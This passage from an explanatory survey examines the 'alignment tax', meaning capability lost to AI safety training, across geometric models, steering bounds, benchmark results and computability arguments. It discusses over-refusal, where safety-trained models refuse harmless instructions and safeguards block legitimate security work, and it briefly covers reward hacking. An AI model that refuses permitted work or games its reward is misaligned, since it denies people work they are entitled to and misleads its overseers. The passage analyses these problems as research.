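When the safety and capability directions are 120° apart, the full safety gain lowers capability by 0.5. But a developer can instead get 87% of that gain without losing any capability, or raise both safety and capability by 0.5. At 60°, the full safety gain raises capability by 0.5. Every safety gain requires a loss of capability only if the two directions are exactly opposite.

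Young's "alignment tax rate" is $\cos^2\alpha$. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is 0.25 for both a gain of 0.5 (at 60°) and a loss of 0.5 (at 120°). Young also describes the tradeoff at $\alpha=0$ as unavoidable, but there the formula reduces to $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. The loss is unavoidable at $\alpha=180°$. The rate does give the correct safety gain available without any change in capability, $B\sqrt{1-\text{rate}}$.

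Safety of this kind involves no loss of capability only when compared with the model before training. A developer who used the whole shift for capability would have raised it by 1. So if safety and capability have to share one limited shift, getting the 87% still means giving up possible gains in capability.

For several capabilities, the rate measures how much of the safety direction lies in the space that the capability directions span. Young splits this rate into two parts. The first comes from real connections between safety and a capability, and a larger model does not remove it. The second arises because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If $m$ unrelated capabilities point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the second part is about $m/d$. With 100 capabilities, it falls from 10% at 1,000 dimensions to 1% at 10,000.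 It does not fall if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

Young predicts that the overlap remains in large models for chemistry and persuasive writing, because their harmful and harmless uses draw on the same knowledge, but not for arithmetic and translation. These predictions are untested. Depending on its sign, a lasting overlap may mean that safety training always helps a capability.

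The theory assumes that concepts are linear directions, that training makes only small changes, that a single layer can represent the whole model, and that the safety direction is already known. Because it averages over inputs, it does not cover attacks designed to find the worst input. Departures from linearity could reduce the loss as easily as increase it, so the predicted tradeoff is not necessarily a lower bound on the difficulty, contrary to what Young suggests. The frontier applies only to small changes to one existing model. Training a new model on different data may produce different directions and a different angle between them.

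### Steering a finished model

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved bounds for a method that needs no further training. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's representations while it is answering. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1, always misaligned, to 1, always aligned. If the vector separates good answers from bad ones, steering with strength $r$ gives a score of at least

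$$\tanh(ar+\operatorname{arctanh}s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the score without steering and $a$ depends on the model. For an unrelated question that the model would otherwise answer correctly with probability $P_0$, the probability of a correct answer is at most

$$\frac{P_0}{P_0+k(1-P_0)(1+br^2)},$$

with constants $k$ and $b$ that depend on the question and the model.

With $s_0=-0.5$, $P_0=0.9$ and all the constants set to 1, a steering strength of 0.1 raises the guaranteed score by 0.08 and lowers the limit on accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Doubling the strength doubles the gain in the guaranteed score to 0.16 but quadruples the drop in the accuracy limit to 0.36 points. At a strength of 2, the score is at least 0.90, but accuracy is at most 64%.

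The loss grows with the square of the steering strength because Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to the scores of unrelated answers. Suppose the noise raises one wrong answer's score by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.5. This multiplies their weights by 1.65 and 0.61, which average 1.13, so wrong answers gain weight overall. For small shifts, this average exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the square of the noise.

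This lower bound on the loss covers only steering with vectors that disturb unrelated answers at random. Even then, it doesn't always hold. If ten words make up most of the probability for an answer, the bound holds with a probability of 80%. The theorem doesn't cover a vector that leaves other abilities unchanged. In Young's geometry, such a vector exists whenever some part of the safety direction lies outside the space of capabilities.

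### What the losses measured so far can establish

Measuring individual training methods cannot prove that a loss of capability is necessary. The smallest loss anyone has achieved at a given level of safety is only an upper bound on the necessary loss.

Early measurements were mixed. Askell and colleagues saw coding get worse in small models and better in large ones. Young reports that Ouyang and colleagues found "minimal regressions" on language tasks in 2022, after training models on human feedback. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* notes that mixing pretraining data into that training can reduce such losses but takes more computation.

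In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and found that averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave the best balance. Under Young's geometry, there still seems to be room for improvement. At 120°, halving the full safety shift gives a safety gain of 0.5 and a capability loss of 0.25, but a shift in the table above gives the same safety gain and raises capability by 0.5.

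Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set paired harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while the other contained long chains of thought. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

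| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model much safer but erased all its gains from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. Two sets of examples can't establish that, and another of their results suggests a different explanation. When they trained another model, LIMO32B, on the long safety reasoning, its score on a science test fell by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer, something else about the training must have lowered its score.

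One possible cause of the loss is that the examples were unlike the model's own writing. The long safety reasoning lowered a third model's science score by only 1 point. That model and the examples both came from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that familiar data does less damage. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes part of the loss to training on responses the model did not write. Imitating a whole response changes how the model reasons in general, although only a few words matter for safety, so the paper's method concentrates training on those words.

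*SAFEPATH* goes further and trains a reasoning model to begin its reasoning with eight fixed tokens, or word fragments, when a prompt is harmful, with no safety training on the rest of the reasoning. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced harmful responses by up to 90% while maintaining reasoning performance, and it took about 296 times less computation than training on short refusals. The 31-point loss in the table therefore seems to come from one crude method. Another remedy, surveyed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

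### Training that avoids existing abilities

If safety training makes a model less capable by interfering with what it already knows, a developer can try to remove the interference. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the parameters most affects a goal. The method computes gradients on a few sets of general tasks and removes the part of each safety update that lies in their directions. For example, if the safety update is (3, 4) and the general tasks depend only on the first number, the method uses (0, 4) instead. The update keeps 80% of its length and, to a first approximation, leaves performance on the general tasks unchanged.

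This raised the average gain from safety training from 34.0% to 42.7% for models from the Qwen family and from 19.7% to 33.0% for models from the Llama family. The average combines tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it does not measure the loss of capability separately. A related method restricts safety updates to directions that do not affect general tasks (the null space of those tasks). Young reports that performance fell by less than 1% on most benchmarks, and that the largest drop was 2.67%, on mathematics and coding.

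A simpler technique is low-rank training, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them that is limited to a few directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with ordinary training of all the weights. Both methods used the same 4,000 examples, each pairing a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) with a safe answer.

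| Model | Safety training | Successful attacks | Knowledge test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low-rank | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

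The Llama rows are the clearest evidence that the method matters. Low-rank training let through 0.4 percentage points more attacks but reduced the loss on the knowledge test from 45 points to 1. The Qwen comparison is less clear because the low-rank version was noticeably less safe on this test, letting through about one attack in 13. These figures don't show how much worse it would have become at mathematics if it had been trained to let through only one in 2,000. On two other sets of attacks, its failure rate was about 1%.

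The score of 9.3% is well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers of the badly affected models and found that they often refused harmless instructions. Llama's low score was therefore probably due to refusals rather than lost general knowledge. Such refusals still make the model less useful, but a developer can reverse them more easily than a loss of knowledge.

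With low-rank training, a third model, Mistral-7B, still lost 3.5 points on the knowledge test, though it gained 2.6 on the mathematics test. All these safety figures are success rates for known attacks, so the results give upper bounds on the capability loss needed to pass a particular safety test. A proof of safety against every attack could require a larger loss.

### Teaching safety earlier

Safety training usually comes last, when it can disturb abilities the model has already acquired. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put safety material into the original training data instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and in one version about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. In tests where the model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned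 choices fell from 45% to 9%. On topics the synthetic documents didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 6%.

After identical further training, the model trained with the documents averaged 0.45 on seven capability tests, compared with 0.49 for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave 0.47. Scores on individual tests varied more. The first model scored 0.55 on a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 0.66 without the documents, while one of the models given the documents late did slightly better on arithmetic word problems than the model without them. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance, and a difference of 0.02 may be mostly noise.

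*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and the final training. The model wrote structured notes and reasoning for both safety prompts and general tasks, covering what the user wants, which facts matter and what an answer might lead to. A second model filtered out poor examples, and the first model then trained on the rest.

| Model | Successful attacks, before → after | General score, before → after |
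|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% → 8.4% | 29.8 → 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% → 6.6% | 47.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 4.9% | 70.3 → 77.1 |

These figures do not show how much of the large gain in capability came from safety training, because the training mix also included general tasks and the comparison was with a raw model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. A model trained only on the general half of the mix might have scored even higher. Zhao and colleagues also made a more informative comparison by giving both kinds of model the same final training, after which both had learned to follow instructions. The mid-trained models were then safer and had not lost general capability.

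### The loss depends on the test and the language

The same safety training can appear to help or harm a model, depending on which tests are averaged. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports five scores for each of four models after safety training. Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on a science test and gained 14.3 on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The smaller Gemma-2-2B gained an average of 0.7 points across all five tests, but lost an average of 1.4 when TruthfulQA was excluded. Its average capability score therefore fell only if TruthfulQA is counted as a test of safety rather than capability.

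Training for helpfulness can also lower general scores, so such losses are not specific to safety. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on people's preferences about helpful answers. With all the data, the model gained 3.8 points on the trained goal and lost 5.4 on general tests. With a random subset, it gained 3.2 and lost only 2.1. But the subset lowered the coding score by 7.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the full data.

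The way a tax is defined can also create one. *SAVeR$^2$* counts a fall in reasoning scores as a tax but a rise as zero tax rather than a negative tax. If safety training had no effect and chance moved each score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average tax over many experiments would still be 0.4 points.

Most of these tests are in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four safety-trained models with versions of them in which the direction in the weights responsible for refusals had been removed. The models answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), in English and five other languages. An AI judge picked the more helpful answer. The paper's "Safety Cost" is how often the judge preferred the version without refusals, counting ties as half.

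| Model | Average Safety Cost outside English, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 points |

A higher Safety Cost does not necessarily mean that safety training made the answers worse. For the first three models, the judge preferred the altered version only about 41% of the time in Chinese, Korean and Thai, so it still found the safety-trained answers more helpful overall, but by a smaller margin than in English. Longer answers explain part of the difference, since Gemma's figure drops from 19.3 to 13.3 points among pairs of similar length. Qwen3's negative figure is not an advantage, because its safety training largely failed outside English.

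Removing refusals from a finished model might damage it in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 of their 80,000 training examples. Those 20,000 were English safety examples for one version and ordinary examples for the other. In English, the judge preferred the version without safety examples 57.9% of the time, so the safety examples made the model less helpful on this kind of question. In four other languages, the judge preferred that version an average of 41.6% of the time.

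The extra loss in some languages is probably unnecessary. In most of the models, safety training made Chinese answers safer by nearly as much as English ones, yet the Safety Cost was higher in Chinese. A developer could have the model translate a Chinese question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. A Chinese speaker would then lose no more than an English speaker does, apart from translation errors and extra computation.

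### Requests with unclear intent

Some losses would remain even if safety training did not damage a model's abilities. A question about how a piece of malware spreads may come from someone defending a network or someone planning an attack. If the model receives only the question, it has to treat both people alike.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a well-meaning user sends request $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a malicious user does. A model answers request $x$ with some probability and refuses otherwise. Let $H$ be the share of well-meaning users it helps and $M$ the share of malicious users it helps. The difference $H-M$ is largest if the model answers exactly those requests that are more common among well-meaning users, so it can't exceed the total variation distance $D$ between the two distributions. It follows that

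$$(1-H)+M\;\ge\;1-D=\sum_x\min\{p(x),q(x)\}.$$

The right side of the inequality is the overlap of the two distributions. The share of good users refused and the share of bad users helped always add up to at least that overlap. The inequality has the same form as the first section's bound for the agent that could not tell whether a gamble was safe.

An invented example shows the size of the tradeoff.

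| Request | Share among well-meaning users | Share among malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 90% | 0% |
| Unclear | 10% | 60% |
| Clearly harmful | 0% | 40% |

The overlap is 10%. If the model answers all unclear requests, it refuses no well-meaning users but helps 60% of malicious ones. If it refuses all of them, it helps no malicious users and turns away 10% of well-meaning ones. To help at most 6% of malicious users, it has to refuse 90% of unclear requests, and so 9% of well-meaning users. The inequality guarantees only that it refuses at least 4% of well-meaning users. The model reaches the exact frontier by refusing requests in decreasing order of the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

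How readily a developer should have a model refuse unclear requests depends on how rare malicious users are and how much damage they can do. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, only 0.6% of unclear requests come from malicious users. Refusing them all turns away about 167 well-meaning users for each malicious one. That may be worthwhile for questions about dangerous viruses but hardly for questions about picking locks.

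A more capable model can get closer to this frontier by reading each request more accurately, but it cannot get below it, because the limit comes from the requests themselves. Malicious users can make the tradeoff worse by imitating well-meaning ones. If the imitation is perfect, $D$ is 0, and a model that refuses 90% of malicious users must also refuse 90% of well-meaning ones.

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It added safeguards that pass queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Anthropic tuned them conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so they caught harmless requests in fewer than 5% of sessions too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the safeguards could affect legitimate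 scientific and security work, and that the company expected this to become less common with further testing.

Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, although the safeguards still blocked some harmless uses. If the newer safeguards protected at least as well, some of the earlier false alarms came from imperfect safeguards rather than from real overlap between harmful and harmless requests.

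Knowing more about the user can reduce the overlap. Anthropic gave a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could therefore restrict Fable 5 without removing any ability from the underlying model. The permanent entanglement of safety and chemistry that Young suggests may also be a problem of deciding whom to help, in which case a developer wouldn't have to make the model worse at chemistry. But checking users takes time and money, and it excludes well-meaning people who can't prove who they are.

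A model can also give a partial answer. Suppose that, for unclear requests in the example, a general explanation without working details gives well-meaning users 70% of the value of a full answer and malicious users only 5%. If the model gives that explanation for every unclear request, well-meaning users lose 3% of their total value and malicious users get 3% of theirs. If it instead refused some requests and fully answered the rest, it would have to turn away 9.5% of well-meaning users to hold malicious users to the same 3%. Partial answers lose this advantage if defenders and attackers need the same details.

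## Does a guarantee for every possible case rule out some capabilities?

Guaranteeing that a model is safe on every possible input requires a proof, and computability theory limits what a general proof procedure can do. By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. "Never gives a harmful output" is such a property, so no checker can correctly sort all AI programs into safe and unsafe ones.

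A checker can still be useful if its only mistakes are rejecting safe programs. Any checker that always finishes and never approves an unsafe program must make some of these mistakes. Suppose a program runs the checker on its own code, then does something harmful if the checker approves it, and otherwise prints "hello" and stops. Approval would make the program harmful, so the checker must reject it. The program then only prints "hello", so the checker has rejected a safe program.

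This rejection doesn't reduce what a developer can build, because a one-line program that prints "hello" does the same thing as the rejected program, and any reasonable checker would approve it. Rice's theorem limits which programs a checker can approve, but users care about what programs do, so capability is lost only if some safe behaviour has no approved program.

For many kinds of harm, every safe behaviour has an implementation that a checker can approve. Suppose a judge program can tell whether any single output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues run the judge on each output of an AI system and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. A checker can approve every system built this way from its structure alone. If the original system was already safe, the judge rejects nothing and the answers stay the same, so the guarantee requires only extra computation. Melo and colleagues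 warn that the default output may lower accuracy, but with a perfect judge this happens only where the original output was unacceptable.

The judge is difficult to write. Nobody has a program that recognises every harmful answer about viruses, and a judge that blocks some harmless answers makes the system less useful.

The filter also works only if the original system finishes its computation. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. Its inputs also have a fixed size, so a checker could in principle try them all, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour photos of 32×32 pixels, so trying them all would take too much computation, which is also the obstacle to exact verification of image classifiers.

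### Languages in which every program halts

A guarantee that a program always halts does rule out some behaviour. Total programming languages allow only programs that halt on every input. List all the programs in such a language that compute functions on whole numbers as $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on, and define

$$d(n)=p_n(n)+1.$$

An ordinary program can compute $d$, and it always halts because each $p_n$ does. But $d$ differs from $p_n$ on the input $n$, so no program in the total language computes $d$. The same argument applies to the programs that any cautious halting checker approves. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post on total languages, mentions the related limit that nobody can write an interpreter for a total language in that language.

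The post also describes Blum's size theorem, from 1967. For any total language and any growth factor, however large (such as $2^{2^n}$), some function that the language can express has a program in an unrestricted language that is shorter by more than that factor. The post explains that a program in a total language has to contain its own proof of termination, which can be very long.

These losses hardly affect practical tasks, because a developer can add a time limit. For example, the program could stop after $10^{30}$ steps and report that it ran out of time. The limited program always halts, and a total language can express it by simulating the original program step by step. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would take about 32,000 years to reach the limit. On any input that the original program finishes within the limit, the limited program gives the same answer.

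Adding the time limit makes the program only slightly longer. The short programs for the functions in Blum's theorem must therefore run, on some inputs, for longer than any limit that a short program can compute.

A developer may still end up with a slower program. In Gödel's T, a simple total language, every loop has to count down by one. The post's example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Repeated subtraction takes three steps for 600,000 and 400,000. A program in T needs a countdown that is certain to last long enough, and the obvious one starts at the sum of the two numbers, a million. Better total languages avoid much of this waste. Another solution is to keep the termination proof separate from the code, so that even a long proof doesn't slow the program down.

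### Safe, trusted and generally capable

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. In the paper's model, a system either answers a question or abstains. It is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI only if it has some chance of answering each question to which a human has a provably correct answer.

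The simplest version of the proof assumes that the system, $A$, always responds. It uses a program $G$ that runs $A$ on the question of whether $G$ always halts. If $A$ outputs yes, $G$ runs forever, and otherwise $G$ halts. A safe system cannot output yes, because that answer would be false. So $G$ halts, and anyone who trusts $A$ can prove it by this reasoning. But $A$ can never output yes, the correct answer, so it is not an AGI.

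The proof is correct, but it does not show that safety lowers performance. Suppose we drop the guarantee and let $A$ make mistakes. If $A$ outputs that $G$ halts, $G$ runs forever, and if $A$ outputs that $G$ doesn't halt, $G$ halts. Either answer is wrong, so an unsafe system cannot solve this problem either. Assuming safety only helps people predict what $G$ will do.

The result also depends on a very demanding definition of AGI, which compares one system with all humans and counts a single missed question as failure. A person would fail a similar test. Suppose $G$ phoned a mathematician, Alice, then ran forever if she said that $G$ halts and halted otherwise. Alice could never correctly say that $G$ halts, but her colleagues could. A second AI system that trusts $A$ could also answer the question about the original $G$. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that for any improved system there is another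 program whose halting it cannot correctly decide. This is true, but each such program is a problem only for the system it consults. They accept that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

They also proved a version with a time limit. For any number of steps $T$, some program has a short proof that it does not halt within $T$ steps, but a safe system $A$ needs almost $T$ steps to say so. Dropping the guarantee doesn't help here either, because the program halts soon after $A$ answers, which would make an earlier answer false.

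In a version that allows some errors, the requirement does rule out correct answers. If a system says "halts" with probability $p$, the program's true chance of halting must be within 25 percentage points of $p$. Panigrahy and Sharan's program runs the system repeatedly to estimate $p$, then runs forever if the estimate is above a half and halts otherwise. Only a system that always abstains meets the requirement, although the program then halts with a probability of at least 99%. Without the requirement, a system could say "halts" 49% of the time and almost always be right when it did. The requirement rules this out because it treats how often a system gives an answer as its confidence in that answer.

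The published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". "Accurate" is the better word because the theorem is about false statements, not harm in general.

### Correct outputs that a cautious generator leaves out

A system that writes text can often avoid a difficult case by producing something else. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a generator that sees valid strings from an unknown language, one at a time. The generator knows only that the language is on a list of candidates, which may be infinite. After some finite time, it must produce only valid strings that it has not yet seen. The paper proves that some generator can do this for every countable list of candidates, even when no learner could identify the true language.

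In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it, the generator keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before it, and picks new strings from a candidate far along the chain. The chain eventually includes the true language, and every later candidate is contained in it, so the new strings are valid. But such a candidate may be much smaller than the true language. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a tradeoff between validity and breadth is necessary. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes the tradeoff as one between hallucination and mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

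A simple example shows that the tradeoff is sometimes unavoidable. Number all foods 1, 2, 3 and so on. A guest can eat either everything or everything except one food, and a cook sees only which foods the guest has eaten safely. After $n$ meals, the cook offers only untried foods with numbers above $n$. Eventually $n$ reaches the dangerous food's number, and every later offer is safe. But if the guest has tried 600 of the first 1,000 foods after 1,000 meals, the cook leaves out the other 400, although at most one is dangerous.

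Every cook who eventually makes only safe offers must, in some cases, keep leaving out safe foods. An opponent can force this by choosing the order in which the guest eats the foods and holding one back. The cook eventually has to stop offering that food, in case it is the dangerous one. The opponent then lets the guest eat it and holds back another. If this continues forever, every food is safe for the guest, yet the cook has left out a safe food infinitely many times.

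Negative examples remove the obstacle. With reports of dangerous foods, the cook can offer everything not yet reported. The same idea works for any countable list of candidate languages if the generator eventually learns whether each string is valid. The generator uses the first candidate consistent with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before the true one misclassifies at least one string, and that string's label rules the candidate out. The generator therefore eventually settles on the true language and can produce every string in it.

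The lost breadth therefore comes from having only positive examples, and human supervision can supply negative ones. The generator may make mistakes before the labels arrive, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee also allows early mistakes. Tolerating a small risk helps too, since a cook who picks at random from the 400 untried foods chooses the dangerous one at most 0.25% of the time.

### How much people have to tell a system

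If safety means acting on people's values, someone has to convey those values to the system. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, asks how much communication this takes. $N$ agents, including humans, have to agree on $M$ objectives to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least of order

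$$MN^2\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The case of one person and one AI system shows where most of this formula comes from. Suppose each objective is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows, and the system has to learn it to within 0.01. The system must then distinguish 50 ranges of width 0.02, which takes about 5.6 bits per objective. Ten unrelated objectives take about 56 bits, and 10,000 take about 56,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, the size of a short text file.

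The bound may be too pessimistic for larger groups. The factor $N^2$ comes from adding up the requirements of all pairs of agents, as in the proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. If all agents instead sent messages through one central agent, it seems the total would grow only in proportion to $N$.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". That follows only if the number of independent objectives is enormous, for example if people's preferences about each of $2^{300}$ possible situations were unrelated. Human values are probably much more regular than that. The theorem also bounds only the effort of specifying the objectives, not how well the system performs once it has the 7 kilobytes.

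In an online discussion of the result, one commenter suggested that pretraining could supply most of the bits. If a model can infer human values from its training text, people only have to identify the right description. Nayebi replied that identifying it requires resolving the same ambiguity, so the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter accepted this but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about $10^{15}$ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

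Both are right, but how hard the bits are to obtain matters more for the alignment tax. Developers collect the training text anyway to make the model capable, so only the remaining bits add to the tax. If pretraining narrows the possibilities to a million equally likely sets of values, people need to supply only about 20 more bits to pick one.

Nayebi's other main result is that when a system learns from a limited number of samples and there are very many possible situations, some reward hacking is inevitable somewhere. Reward hacking means behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. It occurs because rare, harmful situations are likely to be missing from the data. For instance, a situation that arises once in a million samples has a 99% chance of not appearing in a set of 10,000. Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations rather than trying to cover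 everything.

### What *The Alignment Trap* proves

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that five independent proofs show that capable AI systems are impossible to align. One of these proofs, about how hard it is to check whether a system is safe, is largely sound. It uses a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables and a system that takes values for those variables as input. The system acts safely when the values make the formula true and unsafely when they make it false. It is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and there is probably no fast method of deciding that for every formula. The result also holds if the system may fail on a share of inputs smaller than $2^{-m}$.

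Yao argues that powerful systems will need an error rate of at most one in a billion, but the theorem doesn't show that such a rate is hard to check. With $m \geq 30$ input bits, $2^{-m}$ is less than one in a billion, so the theorem does not cover that tolerance. With fewer bits, a developer could test every input, since there are at most 537 million. For larger systems, about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resemble real use. Running that many tests would take a lot of work, but it is possible. Random tests would not protect against an attacker who searches for the few inputs that fail.

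Another of Yao's theorems states that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen system has no chance of being safe. This contradicts an experiment in the same paper, in which 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold. The proof shows that a small change can make a system slightly less safe, but a system that is safer than the threshold requires stays safe if the change is small enough. Yao also argues that the result extends from perfect safety to any error tolerance. That argument assumes that every system that meets a loose tolerance also meets a strict one, but only the reverse is true.

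A related theorem, that training will almost never reach a safe system, assumes as an axiom that safe systems are extremely rare. Even if they are, rarity alone would not make them hard to find. Networks that can write English are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them because it does not search at random.

Yao's most relevant claim about the alignment tax is that capability and safety gradients are "generally anti-aligned", so that making a system more capable makes it less safe. Yao only sketches a proof, which assumes that capability comes from learning broad patterns and safety from respecting sharp, arbitrary exceptions. Smoothing over the exceptions would then improve capability and harm safety. But many capabilities also depend on exceptions, such as irregular verbs or the rules of chess, and some safety behaviour follows broad patterns.

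Even if the gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, the model would not necessarily lose capability. In Young's geometry, a loss is unavoidable only if the directions are exactly opposite, which Yao does not prove.
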